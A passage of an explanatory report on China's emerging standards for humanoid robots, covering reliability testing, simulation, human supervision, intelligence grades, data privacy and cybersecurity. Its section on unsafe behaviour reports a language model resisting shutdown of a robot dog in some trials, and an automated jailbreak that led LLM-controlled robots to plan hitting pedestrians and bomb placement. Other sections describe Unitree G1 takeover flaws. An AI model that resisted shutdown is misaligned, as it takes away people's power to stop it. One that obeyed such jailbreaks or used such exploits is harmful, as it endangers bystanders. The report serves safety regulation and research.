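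The plan allows a 20% risk of passing a robot whose true MTBF is only 1,000 hours, while even a robot with a true MTBF of 3,000 hours has only a 58% chance of passing. Both results follow from the small number of test hours, and a longer test would cost more.

The plan also assumes that faults are equally likely at any age. The draft allows other statistical models when faults cluster early or increase with wear, but a short test may end before the wear appears. For example, running ten robots for 161 hours each may not reveal that a gear wears out after 800 hours. Laboratories may also use heat to speed up ageing. Under the draft's formula, an hour at 55 °C counts as about 12 hours at 25 °C. This is reasonable for ageing electronics, but it does not increase the robot's exposure to unfamiliar objects or slippery floors.

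The draft's list of typical faults includes failed fall detection, an emergency stop button that does not work and a collision guard that does not react. It places them alongside blurry cameras and blank screens, without assigning them a severity. A failed emergency stop presumably endangers safety and ends the test, but the draft would be clearer if it included this. Even with that clarification, a 1,610-hour test is far too short to find a fault that occurs once in a million hours.

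One of the draft's performance checks relates more directly to the safety of bystanders. The robot must complete three runs in each of six set-ups without touching anything: one with a table, one with a long obstacle, one with a person standing still, and three with a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A robot that passes all 18 runs could still have a true collision rate of up to 15% per run (at 95% confidence).

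### Test methods and simulation

Two companies can report the same success rate after very different tests, so thresholds need common test methods. According to Securities Times, work on seven national standards for testing humanoids began in Wuhan on 13 August 2026. Their subjects include general rules, perception, decision-making and motion control, and largely match those of the technical series. More than 200 people from universities and from makers such as Unitree and Xiaomi's robotics business attended the launch.

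The technical series took about 18 months from approval to publication. If the test methods take as long, they will appear in early 2028, almost a year after the thresholds come into force. Until then, laboratories will have to use whatever procedures the technical standards contain, or borrow from elsewhere. Many of the checks in the Shanghai draft come from GB/T 38124, a 2019 standard on testing service robots. Laboratories could also use the new ISO 18646-5 for legged robots. According to China Central Television, it covers movement on stairs and slopes, as well as perception, interaction and decision-making in tasks such as inspection or search and rescue.

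An industry standard for embodied AI in general, YD/T 6770—2026, has been in force since 1 June. Guo reports that it covers how to set up the test environment, build a library of tasks, run the test and calculate the results, both in simulation and with real robots. Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, expects it to help buyers choose products and to stop bad products from driving out good ones. In Germany, Fraunhofer IPA (2026) has developed a benchmark that lets makers and buyers have an independent third party analyse a humanoid. Its criteria include energy efficiency, data security and suitability for cleanrooms.

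The sixth national standard sets a common architecture and test methods for simulation test platforms so that results are trustworthy and repeatable, according to China Central Television. In such a test, engineers place a digital copy of the robot, with its masses, joints and sensors, in a virtual room. The control software receives simulated sensor readings and sends back commands, and a physics program calculates how the body moves. Every company faces the same scenes and rules, according to Beijing Daily.

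Simulation is especially useful for tests that would be dangerous or expensive on a real robot. Engineers can push the simulated robot at every point of its stride, switch off a knee motor, or let it fall next to a virtual child thousands of times. A 2025 draft by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Technology Association, *具身智能机器人仿真技术通用要求*, has separate clauses on simulating faults and sensor noise and on transferring results from simulation to reality.

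Running a simulation does not test the assumptions built into it. If the engineers give the virtual floor more grip than a wet kitchen floor has, the robot will walk safely across it in every run. More runs reduce random error but do not correct that mistake. Contact is particularly hard to model, because small changes in friction, padding or the angle of a foot can turn a recovered stumble into a fall. The simulated robot also follows the design, so it will not have a loose cable or a badly assembled motor unless somebody thinks to add one. Repeating some of the simulated runs on real robots would show how far to trust the rest.

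Testing real robots would take too long to confirm such low failure rates. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a laboratory would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A hundred robots running day and night would take more than three years. ISO 13849-1 therefore relies on component data and the design of the circuit, and neither a virtual examination nor a few weeks of laboratory testing can replace that analysis.

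### Differences between robots of the same model

A test is also weak evidence about the robots a company sells if they differ from the one it tested. The robots that walked badly because of poorly applied motor glue came from the same batch as others that walked well. Chen Zishuai reports that Chen Jianyu, the Robotera founder who gave that example, said small variations can enter at every stage, from parts suppliers to the operating system and the algorithms. Chen Jianyu added that some products work well at first but develop completely unexpected problems after long use. He proposed improving designs quickly and recording past mistakes.

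Suppose 5% of the robots in a large batch have bad glue. A laboratory that tests two robots from the batch, the usual minimum in the Shanghai draft, has about a 10% chance of picking at least one defective robot. Testing 20 raises the chance to 64%. A brief test of every robot before sale would catch those that already walk badly, but not those whose glue will fail after six months.

Reliability is difficult partly because humanoid robots have so many parts. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a production line at the Beijing centre whose robots have over 1,000 parts each. If every part had a one in 10,000 chance of being defective, nearly 10% of the robots would contain at least one defective part. The centre gives each part its own identity code so that it can trace the part through the whole process.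 If a motor fails, the centre could then look for other robots with motors from the same delivery, which can make further failures less likely.

Zhao Tongyang, founder of the robot maker EngineAI, said at the same meeting that a car part may have dozens or even hundreds of established suppliers, while humanoid makers have few to choose from. He also said that a humanoid model stays competitive for one or two years at most. This makes reliability harder to establish, because a manufacturer is already replacing a model by the time it learns how that model ages. It can reuse some evidence if the new model keeps the same motors and brakes, but it has to test the changed parts again.

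### A floor, not a ceiling

E Lei defends the thresholds as "a floor, not a ceiling". He told Beijing Daily that the aim was to guide a young industry early without restricting its choice of technology. Low thresholds let start-ups take part. They also give a common basis for comparison to companies that now count "items sorted per hour" in different ways.

The figures support his description. He says a robot below 200 Hz can hardly move, so this threshold mainly excludes machines that would not work anyway. The walking speed is also modest. The joint cycle figure is only a recommendation rather than a minimum requirement, and the 15 kg load probably is too.

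Factories may need a success rate well above 90%. A 2026 government form for planning trials of humanoids in real workplaces, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表*, includes a sample entry in which a robot plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. The targets are 98% accuracy in recognition and 99% success in plugging, with at most 15 seconds per operation. The entry is only an illustration, and plugging in a known connector is a narrower task than grasping objects in general. But at 15 seconds per operation, or 240 operations an hour, a robot with a 90% success rate would fail 24 times an hour, compared with two or three times at 99%. A factory that needs the higher rate will have to specify it in the purchase contract, along with the performance level of the emergency stop.

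## Autonomous decisions and human intervention

A humanoid that passes every reliability test and has a working emergency stop can still do harm if its software chooses the wrong action. It might put a plastic bowl on a hot stove or hand an elderly man his neighbour's tablets. Limits on hardware failures and contact force would not prevent either mistake, because nothing has broken. China now has a voluntary standard that grades how intelligent a humanoid is and non-binding guidelines on human control, but it does not appear to have a standard on which decisions a humanoid may make alone.

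### Why engineers cannot check a learned model rule by rule

In a conventional robot program, an engineer writes instructions such as "if the gate opens, stop the arm", and a colleague can read them and look for mistakes. Many newer humanoids use a vision-language-action model instead, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movement. It works in a loop:

1. The cameras supply images, and sensors in the joints report the robot's posture.
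2. The network combines these with an instruction, such as "clear the table".
3. It puts out a short series of movements, often covering a second or less.
4. The joint controllers carry out some or all of these movements, and the loop starts again with new images.

The network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusted until the output resembled the examples. No single number corresponds to a rule such as "keep knives away from children", so an inspector cannot look up the rule and correct it. Tests can cover only a tiny share of possible situations. If a kitchen contains 10 movable objects and each can be in any of 20 places, there are about 10 trillion arrangements, without counting the positions of people. Success in 10,000 of them is good evidence of average performance, but the tests could easily miss a rare arrangement that leads to an injury.

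ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) notes that the ability to learn and adapt makes embodied AI systems useful in changing surroundings but also creates new safety problems. Gong Ke, a member of the committee behind China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robots, told Liu (2026, *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线*) that a robot's misjudgement can become an irreversible physical act, whereas a software system may be able to undo its mistake.

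Since nobody can inspect the rules inside the model, a standard must regulate it from outside, by limiting what the robot may do regardless of the model's output, grading what the model can do, or ensuring that a person can stop the robot.

Limits are the most familiar option, and a separate protective function can enforce them by capping the speed of the arms or keeping the robot out of a room. But such limits do not account for what an action means, since pouring bleach into a cup takes the same speed and force as pouring water.

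### When a robot may decide alone

In their March 2026 China Daily interview, Liang Liang and Jiang Lei of MIIT/TC8 called for rules on when robots can make decisions on their own and when humans should intervene. Yu Xiuming, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Guo that the industry's hazards include loss of control during autonomous operation, battery charging, and collisions with mechanical limbs. He added that responsibility is unclear when several parties are involved in an algorithm upgrade or an accident.

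Yin Chengxin later said in his interview with Yang that the committee would develop mandatory safety guidelines and "red-line" standards around the main risks. He also mentioned a market-admission system that would centre on building safety into products from the start. None of the three mandatory humanoid standards proposed in December has autonomy in its title, although the one on ethical design could cover part of the subject.

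The ethics guidelines of 30 November go furthest on human intervention. Wen reports that, under the guidelines, developers of robots that keep learning and adapt their own behaviour should set up a dedicated mechanism for human supervision, define the boundary between what the robot decides and what people supervise, and specify when a person must confirm an action.

A humanoid in a care home could be free to walk along the corridor, pick up a cup and recharge itself. It might need a nurse's confirmation before handing over medicine, and have no permission to unlock the front door. Software outside the model could enforce these limits, for example by keeping the medicine drawer locked until the nurse confirms. If the limits exist only as an instruction to the model, the model may misread them, as it may any other input.

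The proposed mandatory standard on ethical design would require users to confirm intimate physical contact. A general rule for which actions need confirmation would be harder to write, because the danger of an action depends on its setting. For example, opening a cupboard is harmless unless it contains cleaning products and a toddler is in the room. If the robot asked for confirmation before all of its 200 actions a day, staff would soon approve requests without reading them. If it asked ten times a day, they might still read them carefully, but someone would have to decide which ten actions most need confirmation.

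A usable standard would also have to specify who may confirm. A resident with dementia may agree to anything, and a nurse may be on another floor. The robot also needs a default for when nobody answers, and the obvious one, waiting, would be wrong if the robot were holding a pan of hot oil.

### What human control requires

Under the guidelines' general requirements, which apply to all intelligent robots, developers should keep the system under effective human supervision and authorisation, and people should be able to halt it. Xinhua describes mechanisms for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that operations can be "suspended, adjusted or terminated when necessary". The Ministry of Science and Technology's *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a set of general ethical norms for AI, already gave people the right to halt an AI system at any time.

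On a humanoid, the three interventions need different equipment. To suspend a task, the robot must stop its arms while its balance controller keeps running. Adjusting the task means giving the model a new goal or steering the robot by hand. Ending it may mean cutting the power, which carries the same risk of a fall as some stop categories. Transferring control also carries a risk. If the robot is carrying a full pot, a remote operator needs to match the position of its hands before taking over, or the arms may jerk.

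Li Tao, an AI strategy researcher at Nankai University, told Liu that supervision means a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. This requires more than a stop button, and supervisors often have too little time to act. If a supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a mistake and press the button, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s covers 0.75 m in that time, and a hand moving at 1 m/s covers 1.5 m. Human intervention therefore cannot replace automatic limits on speed and distance. It suits slower mistakes, such as a robot walking towards the wrong patient's room.

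A supervisor's ability to intervene also depends on how many robots they oversee. If each robot needs three minutes of help every hour, twenty robots would take up all of the supervisor's time. Even with ten, the supervisor would be busy about half the time when a new problem arose. The accounts of the guidelines mention no maximum number of robots per supervisor, no response time, and no test of whether the supervisor can see enough to judge the situation.

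When a robot keeps learning after it is sold, its supervisors' experience of it goes out of date. For example, staff may stop watching a robot at doorways because it has always paused there, but the next version may not pause. The guidelines ask developers to pay close attention to how learning affects supervision and to keep the robot's behaviour within the range that people can supervise. According to Liu, after a major technical update, added functions, greater autonomy or a change of use, developers should also repeat the risk assessment, repeat the ethics review if necessary, and keep records.

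This provision is probably the most useful one for learned software, since a test result applies only to the version tested. The word "major" is its weak point, because an update that looks minor can alter other behaviour. For example, an update that improves towel folding may change the network that also steers the arms near people. A standard could require a fixed set of safety tests after every update and a full assessment after larger ones. The guidelines support this graded approach in general terms, as Gu reports that assessment and design should vary with the potential harm.

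China's separate rules on AI ethics review are stricter than these non-binding guidelines. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, high-risk projects, including those with highly automated decision-making, must go through a government-led expert review. Applicants submit their technical plans, data sources, risk assessments and contingency plans before the project starts, and the reviewers can ask for changes or reject the project. A project to build a humanoid that learns on the job could plausibly fall into this group, but the review would not check each robot that the company later sells.

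### The intelligence grades of November 2026

The standard that MIIT published on 16 November, SJ/T 12355—2026, deals with what a humanoid is able to do. Its title translates as *Humanoid robots — Grading of intelligent capabilities*. Cnfol, reporting on MIIT's Announcement No. 30, describes four dimensions:

- perception and cognition;
- decision-making and learning;
- execution;
- collaboration and interaction.

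The grades run from L0 to L5 and are meant to turn vague claims of "intelligence" into abilities that makers, laboratories and buyers can describe and compare. Cnfol does not give the criteria for each level or explain how the results in the four dimensions combine into a grade. The method matters because an average could let excellent manipulation hide poor interaction with people, while a grade set by the weakest dimension could not.

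The standard defines six intelligence levels, L0 to L5, as CFi.CN's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026) also states. It is a voluntary industry standard, so no robot needs a grade before sale. The committee's next steps include linking the new standards to testing and certification, according to Cnfol. Some English-language trade articles wrongly say that China certifies each robot at one of five intelligence levels. The figure of five may come from a 2025 standard of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, which used the same four dimensions with levels L1 to L5.

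The grades could still matter commercially. CFi.CN, an investor news site, cites analysts who expect companies with repeatable test records to get onto purchasing lists more easily. Xinhua reports that MIIT's August draft guideline also includes a system for grading humanoids' capabilities.

The labels could mislead buyers because they resemble the levels of driving automation, which also run from 0 to 5. Driving levels describe how the driver and the car share the work. At level 2 the driver must watch the road all the time, while at level 3 the car does so under set conditions and the driver must take over on request. The humanoid grades, as Cnfol describes them, measure ability, so an "L3" label on a humanoid does not by itself mean that nobody needs to watch it.

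### Why a capability grade is not a safety grade

The same humanoid robot, with the same grade, could sort empty plastic bottles behind a fence in a recycling plant or bring residents their medicine in a care home. In this hypothetical example, it makes 300 decisions a day in each place and gets 99% of them right.

| | Sorting bottles | Bringing medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions per day | 3 | 3 |
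| Likely result of a mistake | A bottle in the wrong bin | A resident takes the wrong drug |
| People within reach | None while the fence gate is closed | Frail residents |
| Chance to correct it | A later sorting stage | Only before the resident swallows the tablet |
| Sensible protection | The fence and its gate switch | A nurse's confirmation and a locked drawer |

The robot has the same ability in both jobs but poses different risks. A higher grade may even add hazards, because a more capable robot can open the kitchen door, light the stove and pick up a knife. Greater ability also reduces some risks, since a robot that recognises people better will bump into fewer of them. A buyer can use the grade to judge whether the robot can do a job, but still needs a risk assessment for that job.

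The *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator*, a tool from Germany's Fraunhofer IPA, compares humanoids' technical progress more directly with the requirements of particular applications and shows where the robots still fall short. It is meant to help companies make investment and development decisions, so it doesn't replace a safety assessment either.

### International rules for learned control

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has no separate requirements for learned control. It relies on safety functions, such as speed monitoring, which work the same way when a neural network issues the commands. Learned control does make it harder for the integrator to validate the application. ISO 10218 treats a task program as a set of instructions that defines the robot's task, and the integrator can use those instructions to validate the application. A model that works out its movements from the scene has no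 fixed set of instructions to examine.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes between AI that forms part of a safety function, AI that controls a machine while a conventional safety function protects people, and AI that engineers use only as a design tool. It also sorts AI technology by how far existing functional-safety standards can deal with it. The classes range from simple models that engineers can develop and review under those standards to models for which nobody can yet identify properties and methods sufficient to show that they are safe enough.

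A humanoid can fit both of the first two descriptions. When a laser scanner and a conventional controller slow its arms, the vision-language-action model is not part of the safety function. If the robot must kneel before its power goes off and a neural network controls the kneeling, that network is part of the safety function. The manufacturer then needs either a simpler controller for kneeling or evidence that the network is safe, which existing methods may not be able to supply.

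TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives information but sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which was still in development in 2025, is meant to add them. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples of application. As a technical specification, the series would also be voluntary.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. The control system must not make such a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. An independent body must assess machine-learning systems of this kind that perform a safety function.

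These rules are firmer than anything China has in force for humanoids, but they were easier to write for machines with one job, because defining a humanoid's task as "housework" excludes very little. It is also unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned before sale and no longer changes. If it doesn't, a maker could avoid some of the requirements by freezing the model, though the general rules on safe control systems would still apply.

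### Experiments on unsafe behaviour

Researchers have made robots run by language models behave dangerously without breaking any hardware. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (presented in 2025), Robey and colleagues tested whether hostile instructions could get past a model's refusals. One language model wrote a request, another judged the reply, and a checker confirmed that the robot could carry out the resulting commands. The first model then revised its request and tried again. They tested the method on a simulated self-driving system, a wheeled robot and Unitree's Go2 robot dog, using harmful tasks that included hitting pedestrians and finding places to set off a bomb. The method had a 100% success rate against all three systems.

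In a 2026 report on shutdown resistance in robots, the US non-profit Palisade Research tested whether a person could shut down a robot dog controlled by a language model. The person pressed a button that was supposed to lead to a shutdown. The model took steps to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few for a precise rate (the 95% range is roughly 7% to 65%), and the researchers had designed a shutdown process that the model could interfere with. The result is still directly relevant to a rule that people must be able to end a robot's operation.

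Both experiments used four-legged or wheeled robots and models that have since been replaced, so the percentages do not predict how a humanoid sold today would behave. The same types of failure can occur in a robot with any type of body, and different provisions would catch them.

| Failure | Provision that could catch it | What the provision would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The robot obeys an instruction to hit somebody | Distance and force limits under ISO 10218-2, enforced outside the model | Homes and public places, which the standard does not cover |
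| The robot obeys an instruction to look for a place for a bomb | Authority limits under China's ethics guidelines | A harmful errand made up of permitted actions |
| The model prevents its own shutdown | The guidelines' demand that people can end operation; a conventional emergency stop | A stop that passes through software the model can change |

A confirmation point would do little against the hostile instructions if the attacker is also the person who confirms. Shutdown resistance is simpler to address, because an emergency stop with its own circuit works whatever the model does. The guidelines reportedly call for a way to stop the robot but do not require a separate circuit, which the planned mandatory standards could add. Cnfol's description of the intelligence standard mentions no test for harmful instructions or shutdown resistance, so a robot that followed such instructions and resisted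 shutdown might still receive a high grade.

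## Personal data and cybersecurity

A humanoid has to see people to avoid them, so one in a home also records much of the household's private life. A hacker may be able to watch the family and move the robot's arms. China has no binding privacy or cybersecurity standard specifically for humanoids, but its general data laws already apply to companies that handle the recordings. In December 2026, MIIT proposed a mandatory ethical design standard that would add privacy rules for the robot itself.

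### Two places for data in the February 2026 system

The system's computing part covers the whole life cycle of data and the training and deployment of models, according to the news site Huanqiu. Liang Liang told the Global Times that the safety part also covers networks and data. A recording of an elderly man asking for his pills could fall under both parts, which have different aims. Engineers who train models want many recordings in a common format, while protecting privacy means making fewer recordings and deleting them early.

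Yin Chengxin told Yang that MIIT/TC8's six working groups did not cover the whole life cycle of data. In July 2026 the committee therefore began planning a data working group to write standards on collection, governance and application. The plan does not list deletion separately, though governance could include it. Yin also wants standards to break up "data silos" so that algorithms improve faster. Yicai reported that MIIT's August draft guideline would standardise how companies share data. Sharing measurements of a robot's grip is fairly harmless, but the matching video may show a family in their home.

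### What the robot collects

*汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（一）* (Chen, Yuan and Li, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, describes the flow of data through a robot as a loop. Sensors record the surroundings. The robot and a cloud service then process the data, models choose an action, and the result becomes new data. A single image can both show the robot where it is and identify the person in front of it. Combining data adds to the risk. Footsteps, voices and the position of a wheelchair may each reveal little, but a few weeks of all three can show who lives in a home, when they sleep and how ill they are.

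China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires a company that relies on consent to explain what it will do with the data. Sensitive data, such as biometrics and health information, needs separate consent, and a parent must consent for a child under 14. The law exempts people who handle data for personal or family purposes. This usually exempts the robot's owner, but not a manufacturer that receives the robot's recordings. If all the data stays on the robot, the law may place few duties on anyone. A mandatory product standard would close this gap because it would apply to the robot's design, whoever holds the data.

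Visitors are harder to protect than owners, partly because they are unlikely to create an account before entering a home with a robot. Chen, Yuan and Li point out that people near a robot may never have read its privacy policy. They recommend status lights, spoken notices and sensors that start recording only when something triggers them. The planned ethics standard would require informed authorisation, but 周 and 张 do not say in their summary whose authorisation is needed.

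The same standard would require robots to protect privacy automatically in private settings. A robot that relies on its camera has to look into a bathroom to recognise it. The owner could mark the bathroom on the robot's map in advance, but a living room also becomes private when somebody undresses there. Switching off the camera would protect privacy but might leave the robot unable to detect a person in its path. A compromise is to keep only a depth sensor running, process its readings on the robot and discard them within seconds. The standard would need to specify which sensors stay on and whether the robot may keep moving.

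### Storage, training and disposal

Eight hours of high-definition video takes up about 14 GB at 4 megabits a second. A robot recording eight hours a day would fill 32 GB of storage in just over two days, so its manufacturer has to discard most of the video or send it elsewhere.

Companies have a strong reason to keep this data. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology explains in *具身智能训练场研究报告（2026年）* (2026) that developers expect robot models to improve with more data, as language models did. In another article in the newspaper that interviewed Yin, Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot company 星海图, estimated that a person spends about 120,000 waking hours interacting with the physical world by age 18. According to that article, some companies are now working with local governments to collect data on the scale of a million hours. A thousand household robots, each recording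 three hours a day, would collect a million hours in about 11 months.

A family that lets a robot film the kitchen so it can wash the dishes has not necessarily agreed to let the manufacturer train its next model on the footage. Chen, Yuan and Li advise companies to repeat their legal review before adding feedback from robots to training data. Deletion is also harder after training. A company can erase a video file, but a model trained on it has already changed, and removing the video's influence may require retraining the model. Where deletion is technically difficult, the law requires companies to stop all processing except storage and security measures. It is unclear how this applies to a trained model that thousands of robots are using.

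*全球视角下具身智能高质量数据集政策法规与标准研究* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares rules on embodied AI datasets around the world. It contrasts China's reliance on strategy and standards with the European Union's legal baseline, and recommends that China speed up high-level legislation.

The ethics standard would require timed deletion, but one time limit would not suit everything a robot stores. An image that helps the robot avoid a chair is useful for seconds, while a log of a fall may be useful to investigators for months. Chen, Yuan and Li distinguish temporary task data, operating logs, long-term memory that the user manages, and training data, each with its own retention period.

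The standard would also require encrypted storage of biometric data, such as the face measurements a robot uses to recognise its owner. Encryption protects these data if a thief removes the memory chip. It does little against an attacker who controls the running robot, because the robot has to decrypt the data to use them. It also fails if every robot has the same key and one owner extracts it.

When a robot is scrapped, the data on it would have to be destroyed irreversibly. Ordinary deletion often removes only the reference to a file and leaves its contents in memory. Overwriting the memory or destroying the only copy of the encryption key is more reliable, but neither method removes copies in the cloud. As 周 and 张 describe it, the clause covers scrapped robots. Unless another clause covers resale, a resold robot could still hold a map of the previous owner's home.

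The table compares the five planned clauses with the Personal Information Protection Law.

| Planned clause | What the law already requires of companies that handle the data | What the clause could add |
|---|---|---|
| Informed authorisation | Informed consent where consent is the legal basis, with separate consent for sensitive data | A way to give or refuse permission on the robot |
| Automatic protection in private settings | Collection of no more data than the purpose needs | A specific function in every humanoid |
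| Encrypted storage of biometric data | Security measures that suit the risk, with encryption as one example | Encryption in every case |
| Timed deletion | Storage for the shortest necessary time, then deletion | Fixed periods or automatic erasure |
| Irreversible destruction at disposal | Deletion once the purpose or service ends | A duty and method for the scrapped robot |

The first and fourth clauses mostly repeat existing duties. The second and fifth would add the most, because the law does not specify how to design a robot that will enter bathrooms or eventually be scrapped.

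### Why a security flaw is also a physical hazard

If a hacker takes over a laptop, the owner may lose money or private files. A hacker who takes over a humanoid can also cause injuries, in several ways:

- Changing a stored speed limit from 0.5 to 1 m/s doubles the force of a collision, enough to take even the 5 kg arm in the earlier example over the limit for the chest.
- Delaying the sensor readings makes the robot brake late. A person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot walking at 0.5 m/s close a gap of 1.05 m in half a second. That is more than the whole 0.95 m stopping distance calculated earlier.
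- Cutting the motor power remotely can make the robot fall on somebody.

*具身智能安全* (2025), a China Computer Federation workshop report, warns that attackers could exploit a robot's hardware, software, algorithms or data, putting users' physical safety and privacy at serious risk.

The failure rates used in functional safety do not cover cyberattacks. They describe random failures spread across a fleet and over time, whereas an attacker who finds a flaw shared by all the robots could disable a protective function in thousands of them on the same day. A second safety circuit gives little protection if it runs the same vulnerable software. An emergency stop with its own wiring and a speed limiter that ignores network commands are much better defences.

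### The security study of Unitree's G1

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) analysed the software of Unitree's G1 commercial humanoid, monitored its network traffic and tested its wireless connection.

The robot sent data to outside servers without notifying its operator. It connected within five seconds of starting up and sent a status message every five minutes. The messages contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the temperature and torque of every joint, and a list of active services. These data are mostly technical, but they could show when somebody was using the robot.

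An attacker within Bluetooth range could also take full control of the robot's computer, partly because Unitree had built the same secret keys into every robot of several models. A key extracted from one robot therefore worked on the others.

The evidence for surveillance is weaker than the study's abstract suggests. In the abstract, the researchers call the G1 a "covert surveillance node", but they could not confirm that it sent sound or video to the servers. They found that the robot captured both and had software for streaming video to the cloud. They recorded the status messages for ten minutes, long enough for only two or three of them. A message of about 4.5 kB every five minutes averages about 120 bits a second, but the researchers reported about 1 megabit a second on the main connection, over 8,000 times as much. That rate may reflect a short burst, or the robot may have sent other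 data that they did not decode.

The researchers argue that the transmissions violate EU privacy law, but cite no ruling by a court or regulator. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, and the researchers recommend defences based on the company's AI tool. They also call the G1's security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots may be less secure.

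The longer report behind the study, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), adds that one of the robot's connections handled software updates and incoming commands. Manufacturers need such a channel to fix flaws, but anyone who took it over could change how the robots move. In a second experiment, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an AI agent on the G1. The agent mapped the systems it could reach and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud service, but the researchers did not carry out the attack. A hacked humanoid in an office could therefore threaten the office network as well as the people nearby.

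### Unitree's response and later flaws

*CVE-2025-35027*, the entry for the Bluetooth flaw in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists two Unitree humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two robot dogs. The corresponding entry from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

On 29 September 2025, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Mayoral-Vilches told the magazine that the company had ignored earlier warnings. That spring, researchers had also reported a backdoor in an older Unitree robot dog. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) quotes Unitree's reply that its humanoids and newer robot dogs had a more secure version and were unaffected. This may have been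 true of the backdoor, but it did not rule out other flaws in the humanoids.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the same robot. An attacker within Bluetooth range can use one of them to reach the computer that controls walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree had patched a related check that links cloud accounts to robots, but The Hacker News could not find a software version confirmed to fix either flaw.

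Chinese rules from 2021 require providers of network products to report security flaws to MIIT within two days of learning about them and to fix them promptly. The rules probably cover network-connected humanoids, but they set no deadline for fixes. A humanoid standard could set one and require manufacturers to supply security updates for a minimum number of years. Unitree's founder is a deputy chair of MIIT/TC8, so his company will have a say in any such rule the committee writes.

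### The TC260 report on industrial robots

A separate national committee, TC260, is responsible for China's cybersecurity standards. In March 2026 its secretariat published *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026), a study of embodied AI in industry. It is a research report and imposes no duties. It groups the risks under six headings:

- Network attacks. An attacker who intercepts commands could change the path of a robot arm and cause a collision.
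- Leaks of industrial and personal data. Cameras that film workers could reveal their habits, which attackers could use to trick them.
- Unreliable or manipulated AI models. Altered images could make an inspection system miss defects.
- Loss of control near people. A robot that suddenly accelerates could crush a worker against a fixture.
- Poor testing of robustness. Dust could blind the navigation of a whole fleet of mobile robots.
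- Faults combined with attacks. An attacker could disguise the vibration of a worn gear as normal and delay the alarm.

The most useful addition to ordinary risk assessment is the case of an attacker who hides gear wear. Safety engineers usually estimate how often a gear wears out, and security engineers look for ways into the network. If the two groups work separately, neither may consider this case.

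TC260 found no security policy specifically for industrial embodied AI and proposed eight standards. They would cover basic network protection, data classification, data security management, algorithm security, model security, safe interaction, measures of trustworthiness and algorithm assessment. All eight titles are limited to industrial use, so household humanoids would need other standards.

The closest existing standard for a household robot is the voluntary GB/T 45502-2025, which contains information-security requirements and test methods for service robots. The committee also lists a recommended standard for cars, GB/T 41871-2022, with separate requirements for data from outside the car and from the cabin. A humanoid standard could similarly distinguish between data from the home and data from public places.

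The committee's survey of foreign standards is less reliable. For example, it states that ISO/IEC TR 5469 requires a special form of encryption for force-sensor data, but that document is a technical report and sets no requirements.

### ISO 10218, IEC 62443 and privacy law

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the safety of industrial robots. It requires manufacturers to address attacks that could make an arm move unexpectedly, but not attacks that only let someone watch through the robot's camera.

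IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, goes into much more detail. It has separate parts for the companies that make components, integrate systems and operate them. Its requirements cover user identification, access rights, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to incidents and availability. It defines four security levels by the threat each protects against, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a skilled, well-funded and highly motivated group at level 4. Performance levels in functional safety depend instead on how often a function fails dangerously, so a robot can do well on one scale and badly on the other.

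The series also divides a system into zones and controls the connections between them. In a humanoid, the software for conversation and phone apps could form one zone and the leg controllers another. A flaw in the phone connection should then not give an attacker access to the legs. This separation is meant to prevent failures like the Bluetooth flaw that Laflamme found in the G1 EDU.

China has adopted several parts of IEC 62443 as recommended standards, but the series is written for factories where staff manage accounts and install updates. Families have no such staff, so a household humanoid should ship with secure settings and update itself while it is sitting or charging.

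The table shows which rules would address four incidents with a humanoid in a factory.

| Incident | ISO 10218:2025 | IEC 62443 | Privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker makes the arm hit a worker | Yes | Yes | No |
| A hacker stops the robot's work without endangering anyone | No | Yes | No |
| A hacker copies video of workers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The manufacturer trains a model on that video without a legal basis | No | No | Yes |

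The confidentiality requirements of IEC 62443 protect data only from people without permission to see it. Privacy law determines whether a manufacturer may collect video, how long it may keep the footage and whether a worker can have it deleted, so a well-secured robot can still send its manufacturer more data than the law allows.

From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. China could include a similar rule in its planned mandatory standard on mechanical or electrical safety. The planned ethics standard would cover data privacy, algorithms, interaction with people, social fairness and accountability, but the summary by 周 and 张 does not mention protection against hackers controlling the robot's movements.

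## Emotional influence, vulnerable users and disclosure that the robot is a machine

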